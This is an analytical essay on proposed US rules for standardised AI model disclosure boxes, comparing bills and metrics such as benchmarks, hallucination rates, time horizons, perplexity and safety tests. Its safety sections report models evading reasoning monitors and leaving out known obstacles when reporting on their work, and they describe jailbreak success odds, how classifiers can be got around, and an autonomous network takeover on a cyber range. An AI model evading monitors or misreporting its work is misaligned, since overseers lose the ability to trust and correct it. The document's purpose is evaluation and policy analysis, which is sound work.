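Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, announced a disclosure bill on 24 September 2026. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC would enforce the bill's requirements for certain AI companies. The senators had described what they wanted in letters to eight companies nine months earlier. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2025) reproduces part of the letters, in which the senators called model and system cards "the closest equivalent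 to nutrition labels for AI models".

That comparison is generous, since system cards don't all have the same rows as nutrition labels do. The senators also asked companies to keep monitoring their models after release and to publish new findings about user safety, which ordinary food labels don't provide. A box printed on release day could not include a problem that appears only after millions of people have used the model.

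### A fact sheet from investors

Perault's *AI Model Facts*, an article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), proposes the shortest format. The firm invests in AI start-ups. The developer of a base model, the original model that others may adapt, would publish a brief fact sheet with each new release and correct it if an important entry changed. Perault suggests six entries: knowledge cutoff, release date, languages, company headquarters, links to the terms of service, and results on established benchmarks.

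Most of these would be easy to provide and hard to dispute. Perault compares them to the basic information someone gives when registering a website address, such as a name, a contact and a date. Disclosing the knowledge cutoff can warn users about a limit on what a model can answer. In Perault's example, a model whose training data ends in April 2025 would have no information about who won the basketball finals that June. But many chatbots can now search the web, so the cutoff is a less reliable guide than it once was to which questions a product can answer.

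Perault would have the law set basic presentation rules but leave developers some flexibility, because the sheet has to fit into different products. Some card issuers abused that kind of freedom with the early Schumer box. Perault would let AI developers link to the fact sheet from their terms of service, among other places, and they might hide it there, several clicks deep.

### The proposals side by side

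The proposals differ in how much they would require and in who would write the details.

| Proposal | Compulsory? | Who would decide the format | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 | Yes | The FTC | Introduced in March 2026 and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes | The Commerce Department, if it chose to | Introduced in July 2026 and referred to House committees |
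| READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) | No | NIST, with sections that users can pick | Approved by the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
| Senate disclosure bill | Yes, for certain companies | The FTC would enforce the duties | Announced in September 2026 |
| AI Model Facts | Yes, if lawmakers adopted it | Lawmakers in outline, developers in detail | A proposal from a16z, not a bill |

The READ AI Models Act has made the most progress. The House Science Committee approved it 35 to 0, after adding a ban on participation by "foreign countries of concern". But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to *US HB9925* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking website LegiScan.

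Later that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was one on electricity costs. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Four of the proposals are specific enough to compare row by row. For the template, the entries are only suggestions to NIST.

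| Possible row | H.R. 8094 | FRONTIER Act | READ template | AI Model Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Languages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge cutoff | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company's location | No | No | Place of incorporation | Headquarters |
| Terms or restrictions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Training data | Sources, size and composition | No | No | No |
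| Computing power | Yes | No | No | No |
| General test results | Yes | No | Yes | Established benchmarks only |
| Safety test results | Twelve risk areas | Catastrophic risk | Bias and public safety | No |
| Role of outside testers | No | Yes | No | No |

Only the release date and the languages appear in all four columns. Both are easy to state but would rarely decide a choice between two leading models. The proposals differ most on test results, which would matter more to many buyers and to every regulator.

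Even a simple row, such as the company's location, needs a definition. Many American companies have their headquarters in California but are incorporated in Delaware, so the same company could give one location under the template and another under AI Model Facts. The difference hardly matters to a user who only wants to know whether a model is American or Chinese. An undefined error rate would cause more trouble, because developers could choose the questions that made their own model look best.

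None of the four proposals defines such a rate. They have the rows for a box but mostly lack the common formula and unit that make the APR suitable for one. H.R. 8094 would leave the task of defining these to the FTC, and the READ AI Models Act would give it to NIST. Delegating it is reasonable, since Congress is unlikely to choose benchmarks well and could not update them quickly. H.R. 8094 would have the FTC review its requirements every year, so the agency could replace outdated tests, although each replacement would make it harder to compare new models with old ones.

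### What each side wants in the box

Supporters of H.R. 8094 want the public to know more about how companies build their models. Representative Sara Jacobs' office complains in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) that information about training data and testing is generally not public. Don Beyer, the bill's lead sponsor, told Bloomberg Government for *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that developers should not have to give away their algorithms, but people should have some insight into how developers train and test their models.

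Some of the bill's supporters, such as the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the charity Mental Health America, have narrower interests. Performers have an obvious reason to ask whether a company trained a model on their work, and a mental health charity may care more about how a chatbot responds to someone in distress. Each group can make a good case for adding a row, so an AI box could easily grow, as the Schumer box did.

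The training data rows also have opponents. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed more about creating openings for lawsuits than about transparency. Developers already face several cases over copyrighted training material. For an ordinary user, these rows are probably the easiest to give up, because they are little help in judging how well a model will work. Researchers and copyright owners could still find the details in a longer document.

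The sponsors of the READ AI Models Act want to reach a different reader, someone working at a school, charity or small public agency. Representative Sarah McBride argues that large technology companies can afford to document their models but that such organizations are "left guessing" (Office of Representative Sarah McBride, *McBride Introduces Bipartisan "READ AI Models Act" to Bring More Transparency*, 2025). One employee there may be in charge of purchasing, computer systems and AI, and is a more promising reader than someone who already has a chatbot on their phone.

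The bill is meant for small teams that build or evaluate AI, but a voluntary template might not help them much because the facts they need usually come from the large developer whose model they use. If that developer does not fill in the template, a school can do little more than copy from the system card. Public agencies could address this by refusing to buy a model without a completed template, but the bill would not require them to.

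Perault's main concern is cost. A large company can have lawyers check each disclosure for errors, while a start-up may not employ any. Perault would therefore exclude companies that adapt someone else's model, because they often cannot know how the original developer trained it. That argument is sound for training data but weaker for test results, since adapting a model can change how it behaves, and the company that adapted it is often in the best position to test the new version. Perault accepts that such companies could report benchmarks for their own models.

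Perault also objects to rows that require a developer to predict harm, partly on free-speech grounds. Without those rows, the sheet would avoid many disputes but contain nothing about dangerous abilities. It would suit a user who wants to know whether a model supports Portuguese, but would be of almost no use to a regulator.

Larger companies mostly want one national rule in place of several state ones. TechNet, an industry group, told Bloomberg Government that it supports federal transparency rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, makes a similar argument for uniform standards. A common rule would also help readers, who could not compare models if California and New York each had a different table. But companies may be wary of letting the FTC write the rule. Neil Chilson,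 a former FTC chief technologist now at the Abundance Institute, a technology-friendly think tank, points to complaints that the agency has become politicised.

Safety groups see disclosure as only a start. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) supports H.R. 8094 because it expects transparency to make companies compete on safety. In September 2026, ARI, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others also signed a letter to Senate leaders, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer. They argued that transparency will "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and called for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

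A bill also cannot by itself supply the methods for measuring what a summary box would report. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, commented on OpenAI's published plan for federal rules in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It objected that the plan's comparable transparency reports, severe-risk evaluations and outside audits all depend on methods that do not exist yet. Congress could require a row for cyberattack ability, but somebody would first have to agree on what to measure.

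### A precedent in health records software

The nearest American precedent is a federal rule on predictive tools in health records software, such as programs that warn doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The US health department's office for health information technology published the rule in January 2024, and software developers had to comply by the start of 2025 to keep their federal certification.

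Users had to be able to look up 31 standard items, in plain language, about each predictive tool that a developer supplied with its software. These included the tool's purpose, the patients it was meant for, uses to avoid, the data behind it, its test results, and how often the developer would update it. The items are often called a "model card", but they are much closer to a summary box than a frontier developer's system card is, because the government set the list.

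But the rule did not specify a measure of accuracy. The developer of one sepsis tool could report the share of cases the tool caught, while another developer could report the share of warnings that were correct. A tool can do well on the first measure by warning about almost everyone, and on the second by warning only about the most obvious cases. A hospital comparing the two cards might still not know which tool was better. Developers could also leave some items blank if the information was not available, as long as they said so.

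These tools are easier to describe than a frontier model. A sepsis tool predicts one condition in one kind of patient, and a hospital can later check whether the patient became ill. If 31 items were not enough to make such tools comparable, a shorter list of topics is unlikely to make chatbots comparable when they answer questions about almost anything.

In December 2025, less than a year after developers had to comply, the same office proposed to remove the model card requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation of health software. The Schumer box is harder to abolish because Congress wrote the requirement into TILA. H.R. 8094 would offer some of the same protection, since the FTC could not drop the eight groups of information in the Act. But the agency could change the format or make the entries less detailed in one of its annual reviews.

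## Which figures could describe capabilities and everyday failures

An agency defining the test results for an AI box could start from figures that testers and developers already publish, such as how many questions a model answers correctly, how long a task it can finish and how often it makes things up. Like the APR, a good figure would have a single formula, a familiar unit and a value that the developer knows at release, and it would help readers judge what to expect. Plain facts about a model come closest to this standard, but readers can learn little about its quality from them. The best measure of quality for the box is probably a count of right and wrong answers on a common test run by someone other than the developer.

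### Facts a developer can look up

A developer can copy a model's release date and knowledge cutoff from its own records. Neither date depends on how the model is tested, and each leaves little room to cheat. A rule would still have to define both dates. A company may give a few customers a preview weeks before the public launch. Training data also often thins out in the last months before the cutoff, so the model may have little information about that period.

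The most useful plain fact may be the exact model version. Companies sell several versions under similar names, and a test result applies only to the version and settings tested.

### Benchmark scores and the settings behind them

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. The same model can have two very different scores on one benchmark, even though they appear to share a formula and unit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creator also got 99.9% with a powerful harness, but only 63% with its standard one.

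A harness is the software that feeds tasks to a model and gives it tools. Willison, a programmer and blogger, explains that the more powerful harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, so the model can reuse earlier work. Both scores are correct, just as 21% and 81% can both be correct rates for one credit card, but a developer that could choose between them would be unlikely to print 63%.

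The effort setting, which controls how much computing the model does before it answers, can also change a score. OpenAI's announcement included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so people who use a lower setting may get worse results. The difference is sometimes tiny, as when Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, ran Claude Opus 5 on the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It measured 54.9% at maximum effort and 54.4% one setting lower. Because the difference varies, readers can't apply a standard correction.

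OpenAI changed some of its figures repeatedly around the launch. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the hallucination rate it listed for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2% at first, 2% about three hours later and 4.2% again the next day. The score it listed for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, on a set of very hard math problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. With that much noise, nobody can reliably tell a 2% rate from a 4.2% rate, whereas card issuers must state an APR almost exactly.

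Developers can exploit this noise by running a test under different conditions and publishing the best result, which people in the industry call "benchmaxxing". They can also test a model that customers can't get. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had done this with Llama 4, but its former chief AI scientist later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

Developers can also cheat by training on the test questions, and testers can guard against this by keeping some questions secret. When Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions in its test of factual knowledge, the average scores of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points. So there is little sign that developers have trained heavily on this test's public questions, but the result doesn't rule that out for other benchmarks.

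A fixed benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020. The best model at the time scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. If a 2020 law had required the box to list MMLU scores, that row would have been nearly useless within five years, whereas lenders have had to disclose the APR since 1969.

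Newer tests contain errors too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that the reference answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible. All 99 were text questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the share in the whole exam may be different.

Even a sound score may not predict how well a model will do a buyer's own work. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 15 leading models whose performance fell by about 39% when users gave instructions over several messages instead of all at once. They also cite a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that 21.7% did not define what they were meant to measure.

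Combining many benchmarks into one index reduces the effect of any single flawed test. The research group Epoch AI publishes such an index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the group gave six models, including the top two on its index, real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of an employee. An index is useful for ranking models, but a buyer can't convert a point on it into hours saved or errors avoided.

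### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a familiar unit, time. It gives models software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the horizon is two hours, the model has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The model may need only minutes, and a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean it can work unattended for two hours.

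The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Few employers would be happy with work that fails half the time, so the higher standard would suit a box better, though a developer would prefer to advertise the longer time.

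The estimates have also become less precise as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) discusses METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so the size of the improvement was unclear.

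METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of METR's update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Part of the difficulty is that people differ in speed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to account for this. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, a horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 12 hours could mean anything from about 5 to 28. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The measure is therefore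 much better for tracking the whole field than for reporting a single model's capabilities in a summary box.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By contrast, an extra percentage point of APR costs a borrower the same at any level.

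Readers can also learn little from the horizon about work without a clear right answer. Faisal reports that models still did worse than people on tasks that call for judgement. A software company might find the row helpful, but someone who wants help with a difficult letter would not.

### Right answers, wrong answers and guesses

For many users, the most worrying everyday failure is a confident but false answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that ordinary tests encourage such answers because they reward correct answers and do not penalise wrong ones. A model that guesses will occasionally score points that it could not get by answering "I don't know".

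The firm's own test, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. One of its measures is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate leaves out the questions that the model answers correctly. People could easily misread a 59% rate to mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

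Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and that two models either answer fully or decline. Model A answers 600 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. Model B answers only 400 correctly but guesses wrongly on just 4% of the rest:

- Model A: 400 × 59% = 236 wrong answers
- Model B: 600 × 4% = 24 wrong answers

The figures of 600 and 400 are invented, but Artificial Analysis measured the two rates, one for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026 and the other for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort in October 2026.

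| Possible row | Model A | Model B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers as a share of all questions) | 60% | 40% | A |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% | B |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 23.6% | 2.4% | B |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 28.2% | 5.7% | B |
| Net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) | 36.4 | 37.6 | B, barely |

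A developer that could choose its own row would choose the one that made its model look best. The net score, the firm's main measure, makes the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one. That may be reasonable for a pub quiz, but someone asking about drug doses would want a much larger penalty, which would turn the near tie into a clear win for model B. Someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer model A, because it gives 200 more correct answers.

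I would put the counts in the box: "Out of 1,000 questions: 600 right, 236 wrong, 164 declined." They fit on one line and let readers decide how much a wrong answer matters to them. They would also expose the simplest tricks, such as getting a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question the model is unsure of. An earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis ranking put a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with a rate of 1%. Its count of right answers would show whether it was useful. The rule would also need a separate count for partial answers, or a developer could lower the wrong count by making the model's answers vague.

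A box would have to name the test, because companies use the same term differently. OpenAI's figure of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra comes from an internal evaluation, while Artificial Analysis reported 59% for the slightly newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tests and definitions rather than the versions. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's system card does not give the number of questions in its test.

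Changing a test can alter the scores too. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models were no worse. A box from September would not have been comparable with one from November. The questions are also harder than those most people ask, so 236 wrong answers in 1,000 does not predict how often a model errs in everyday use. A chatbot that can search the web may do better.

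### Getting easy questions right every time

A model that answers a question correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow, because its output varies from one try to the next. If it has a 97% chance of being right each time, and the tries are independent, its chance of being right four times in a row is

0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5%.

The model's chance of answering 100 such questions without a mistake is less than 5%. This matters little to someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, but a lot to a company that wants software to process invoices overnight.

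*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The questions come in families of four similar ones. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to solve families consistently, meaning they had to get all four questions right on repeated tries. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

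A score such as "solves 86 of 100 easy tasks every time" would be simple enough for a box. A developer also could not inflate it by counting only the best of several tries at each task. The developer could still run the whole test repeatedly and report the best run, unless an outsider ran the test.

However, the score doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The researchers included a family of questions only if at least one of five earlier models got its first question wrong in at least one of four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd, so the exam is good at finding weak spots but unrepresentative of ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so people who never upload pictures would see fewer of these failures. Separate scores for text and images would help show this difference.

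Google sells some of the models its exam tests, which is a conflict of interest. It has published only about a fifth of the questions, so outsiders can't check the rest. Still, the top score of 92.4% went to a competitor's model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

### Failures without a correct answer

Some everyday failures involve no false statement. A chatbot might do a pupil's homework instead of explaining it, or encourage a lonely person to depend on it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to measure such behaviour in ten models and want to publish the results as "AI nutrition labels". One model played a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the chatbot, and another judged the chatbot's behaviour. Across 48,540 conversations, the chatbots showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that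 looked for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of those that looked for harm.

Experts reviewed a sample of the automated judge's decisions, and most of them agreed with it in 83.3% of cases, so the judge was wrong, or at least debatable, about one time in six. The simulated users also put pressure on the chatbots, so the results do not show how often real conversations go badly. A developer could also train its model to score well with a similar judge. Parents and schools may care more about how a chatbot behaves than about its mathematics score, but one percentage that combines 809 measures would be hard to interpret. A school could learn more from a few results on specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot explains homework or just does it.

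### OpenAI's proposal for a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing models by their perplexity, a number that comes from training instead of an exam. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should share this number and use it to inform common safety standards.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text that it has not seen. If it gives each correct token a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2, and if it gives each one 25%, its perplexity is 4. When the probabilities vary, the formula for N tokens is

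perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, also known as pretraining loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics.

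In some respects, perplexity is more like an APR than a test score is. It has one formula, developers know its value before release, and nobody has to write an answer key. But Pachocki doesn't intend it to help customers choose. He proposes that developers adopt limits based partly on perplexity and not cross each one until they can monitor and understand AI well enough. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

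Perplexity scores are not comparable if developers measure them on different text, even with the same formula. Raschka, an AI researcher, notes that a low perplexity on news articles does not guarantee a low one on computer code. Models also split text into tokens in different ways, which changes the result. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report. Competitors cannot repeat that test unless OpenAI shares the code. An independent body could solve much of this by testing models on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character instead of per token.

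Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but objects that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

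Other evidence supports this objection. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart. For most of that time, a perplexity row would have barely changed while the products improved greatly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open models with the same perplexity still gained ability 52% as fast as the best open models. It is unclear whether the same holds for the leading companies' closed models.

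Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model, to stay under a limit. In a box for customers, they would have an incentive to make it look better. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would therefore also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and its effect on the speed of AI research.

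These objections to using perplexity alone are convincing. Perplexity could still be useful in a confidential report to regulators, who could use it to track one developer's models over time. I see no place for it in a public box, because nobody can use a loss of 0.76 to judge whether a model will give good advice about a lease.

### The rows filled in

For some of the leading models, Artificial Analysis's published figures are enough to work out the counts of right and wrong answers. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of all the questions wrongly. That is about 70% of the questions it did not answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score is 54 and the hallucination rate is 11%. If *a* is the share it answered correctly, then

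*a* − 0.11 × (1 − *a*) = 0.54,

which gives about 59% right and 4.5% wrong.

The table puts these results next to the other figures. "No figure" means that the results discussed above do not include that exact version.

| Row | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 1,000 hard factual questions | No figure | About 590 (calculated) | 680 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | No figure | About 45 (calculated) | About 220 (calculated) |
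| Hallucination rate | 59% | 11% | About 70% (calculated) |
| Effort setting for the rows above | Maximum | High | Maximum |
| Easy tasks solved consistently | 92.4% | No figure | No figure |
| Very hard mathematics problems | Not comparable (97.6% is for GPT-6 Astra) | No figure | 83% (earlier 87.8%, then 78%) |
| Time horizon | Not comparable (about a working week is for GPT-6 Astra) | No figure | No figure |

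Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon resemble the two models in the invented example. Per 1,000 questions, Fable answered about 90 more correctly than Gemini but also about 175 more incorrectly. On these figures, a hospital might prefer Gemini, while a researcher who checks every source might prefer Fable. Even this comparison is imperfect because each developer defines its own effort settings, and "high" on one model may use more or less computing than "maximum" on another.

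The hallucination rate is the only figure available for all three models, and one of those models is already out of date because Anthropic has released Fable 5.2. To complete the table, a single tester would have to run the same tests on every new version, preferably at the setting most customers get. This is feasible for at least one row, since Artificial Analysis has results for 86 models on its factual test. Long software tasks would be slower and more expensive to include because someone also has to find out how long they take a person.

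## Which figures could describe dangerous capabilities and safety tests

Describing a model's safety takes at least three kinds of figure, whereas a single count of right and wrong answers can describe its factual accuracy. The first kind measures dangerous capabilities, meaning what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. The second measures the strength of the safeguards meant to prevent this. The third measures the model's own conduct, such as whether it hides its mistakes from the person it works for. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so a single safety score would combine results that readers need to see separately.

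### Ability, safeguards and conduct

Developers mostly look for dangerous capabilities in three areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that a model that greatly speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from biology. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October, about three weeks before its release. The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, while human experts averaged about 22%. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures what the model knows rather than what a member of the public could get from it.

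That depends on two layers of safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block requests or answers that the model lets through. SecureBio asked several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra for help with evading the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders:

| Version | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Both layers removed (never released) | 0% |
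| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, after SecureBio reported the problem | 100% |
| Full safeguards | 100% |

A box that gave only the last figure would be accurate, but it would omit that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared a few weeks before release. Most customers would not need to know this, but a regulator might, because attackers can sometimes get past classifiers and developers turn classifiers off for some trusted users.

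Even a high refusal rate may offer limited protection against someone who keeps trying. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards, and the model refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would work is

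1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower. But a reader who saw "91.5% refused" might think the model was safer than it is.

Conduct is the hardest of the three to put into a number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's system card for the two GPT-6.2 models. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. How often such behavior occurs in a test depends on the situations the tester invents, and OpenAI's situations differ from its competitors'.

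### How one result came about

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from testing three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The results are among the clearest so far on dangerous capabilities.

The institute's earlier range simulated a small, weakly defended company. The attack on it had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so a box could have reported its result as either 30% of attempts or 69% of steps.

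The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls. Its designers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

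GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result therefore does not mean that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network.

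Twelve successes also do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). "12 of 12" is a better entry for a box than "100%" because the reader can see how few runs there were.

### What one word leaves out

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability "Critical", and AISI considers its own result consistent with that. The word would fit in a box, but it leaves out the cost, the number of runs and every condition of the test. It also leaves out how well the safeguards work, although they largely determine what an ordinary customer can do with the model.

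The same grade can cover very different abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests the security of AI models, gives separate success rates for four levels of difficulty. The challenges involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

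GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for a model. It solved none of the elite challenges, yet OpenAI already rates it "Critical", the highest grade in its system. A later model that solves half of them will get the same grade. OpenAI also rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, so the grade doesn't distinguish between them.

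A short factual entry would tell readers more: "Broke into a practice company network in 12 of 12 runs. Safeguards off, no defenders, extra starting access. Median cost $168. UK AI Security Institute, December 2026." Few people could judge how worrying this result is, but a security manager could, and a journalist could ask the right questions about it. The entry would still cover only a small part of the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate pages for its biological, cyber and AI research tests, for several kinds of safeguard, and for particular types of deception.

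### What "high" and "critical" mean at each company

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards. Each company sets its own thresholds. At OpenAI, a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up entirely new routes, so it also needs adequate safeguards during development.

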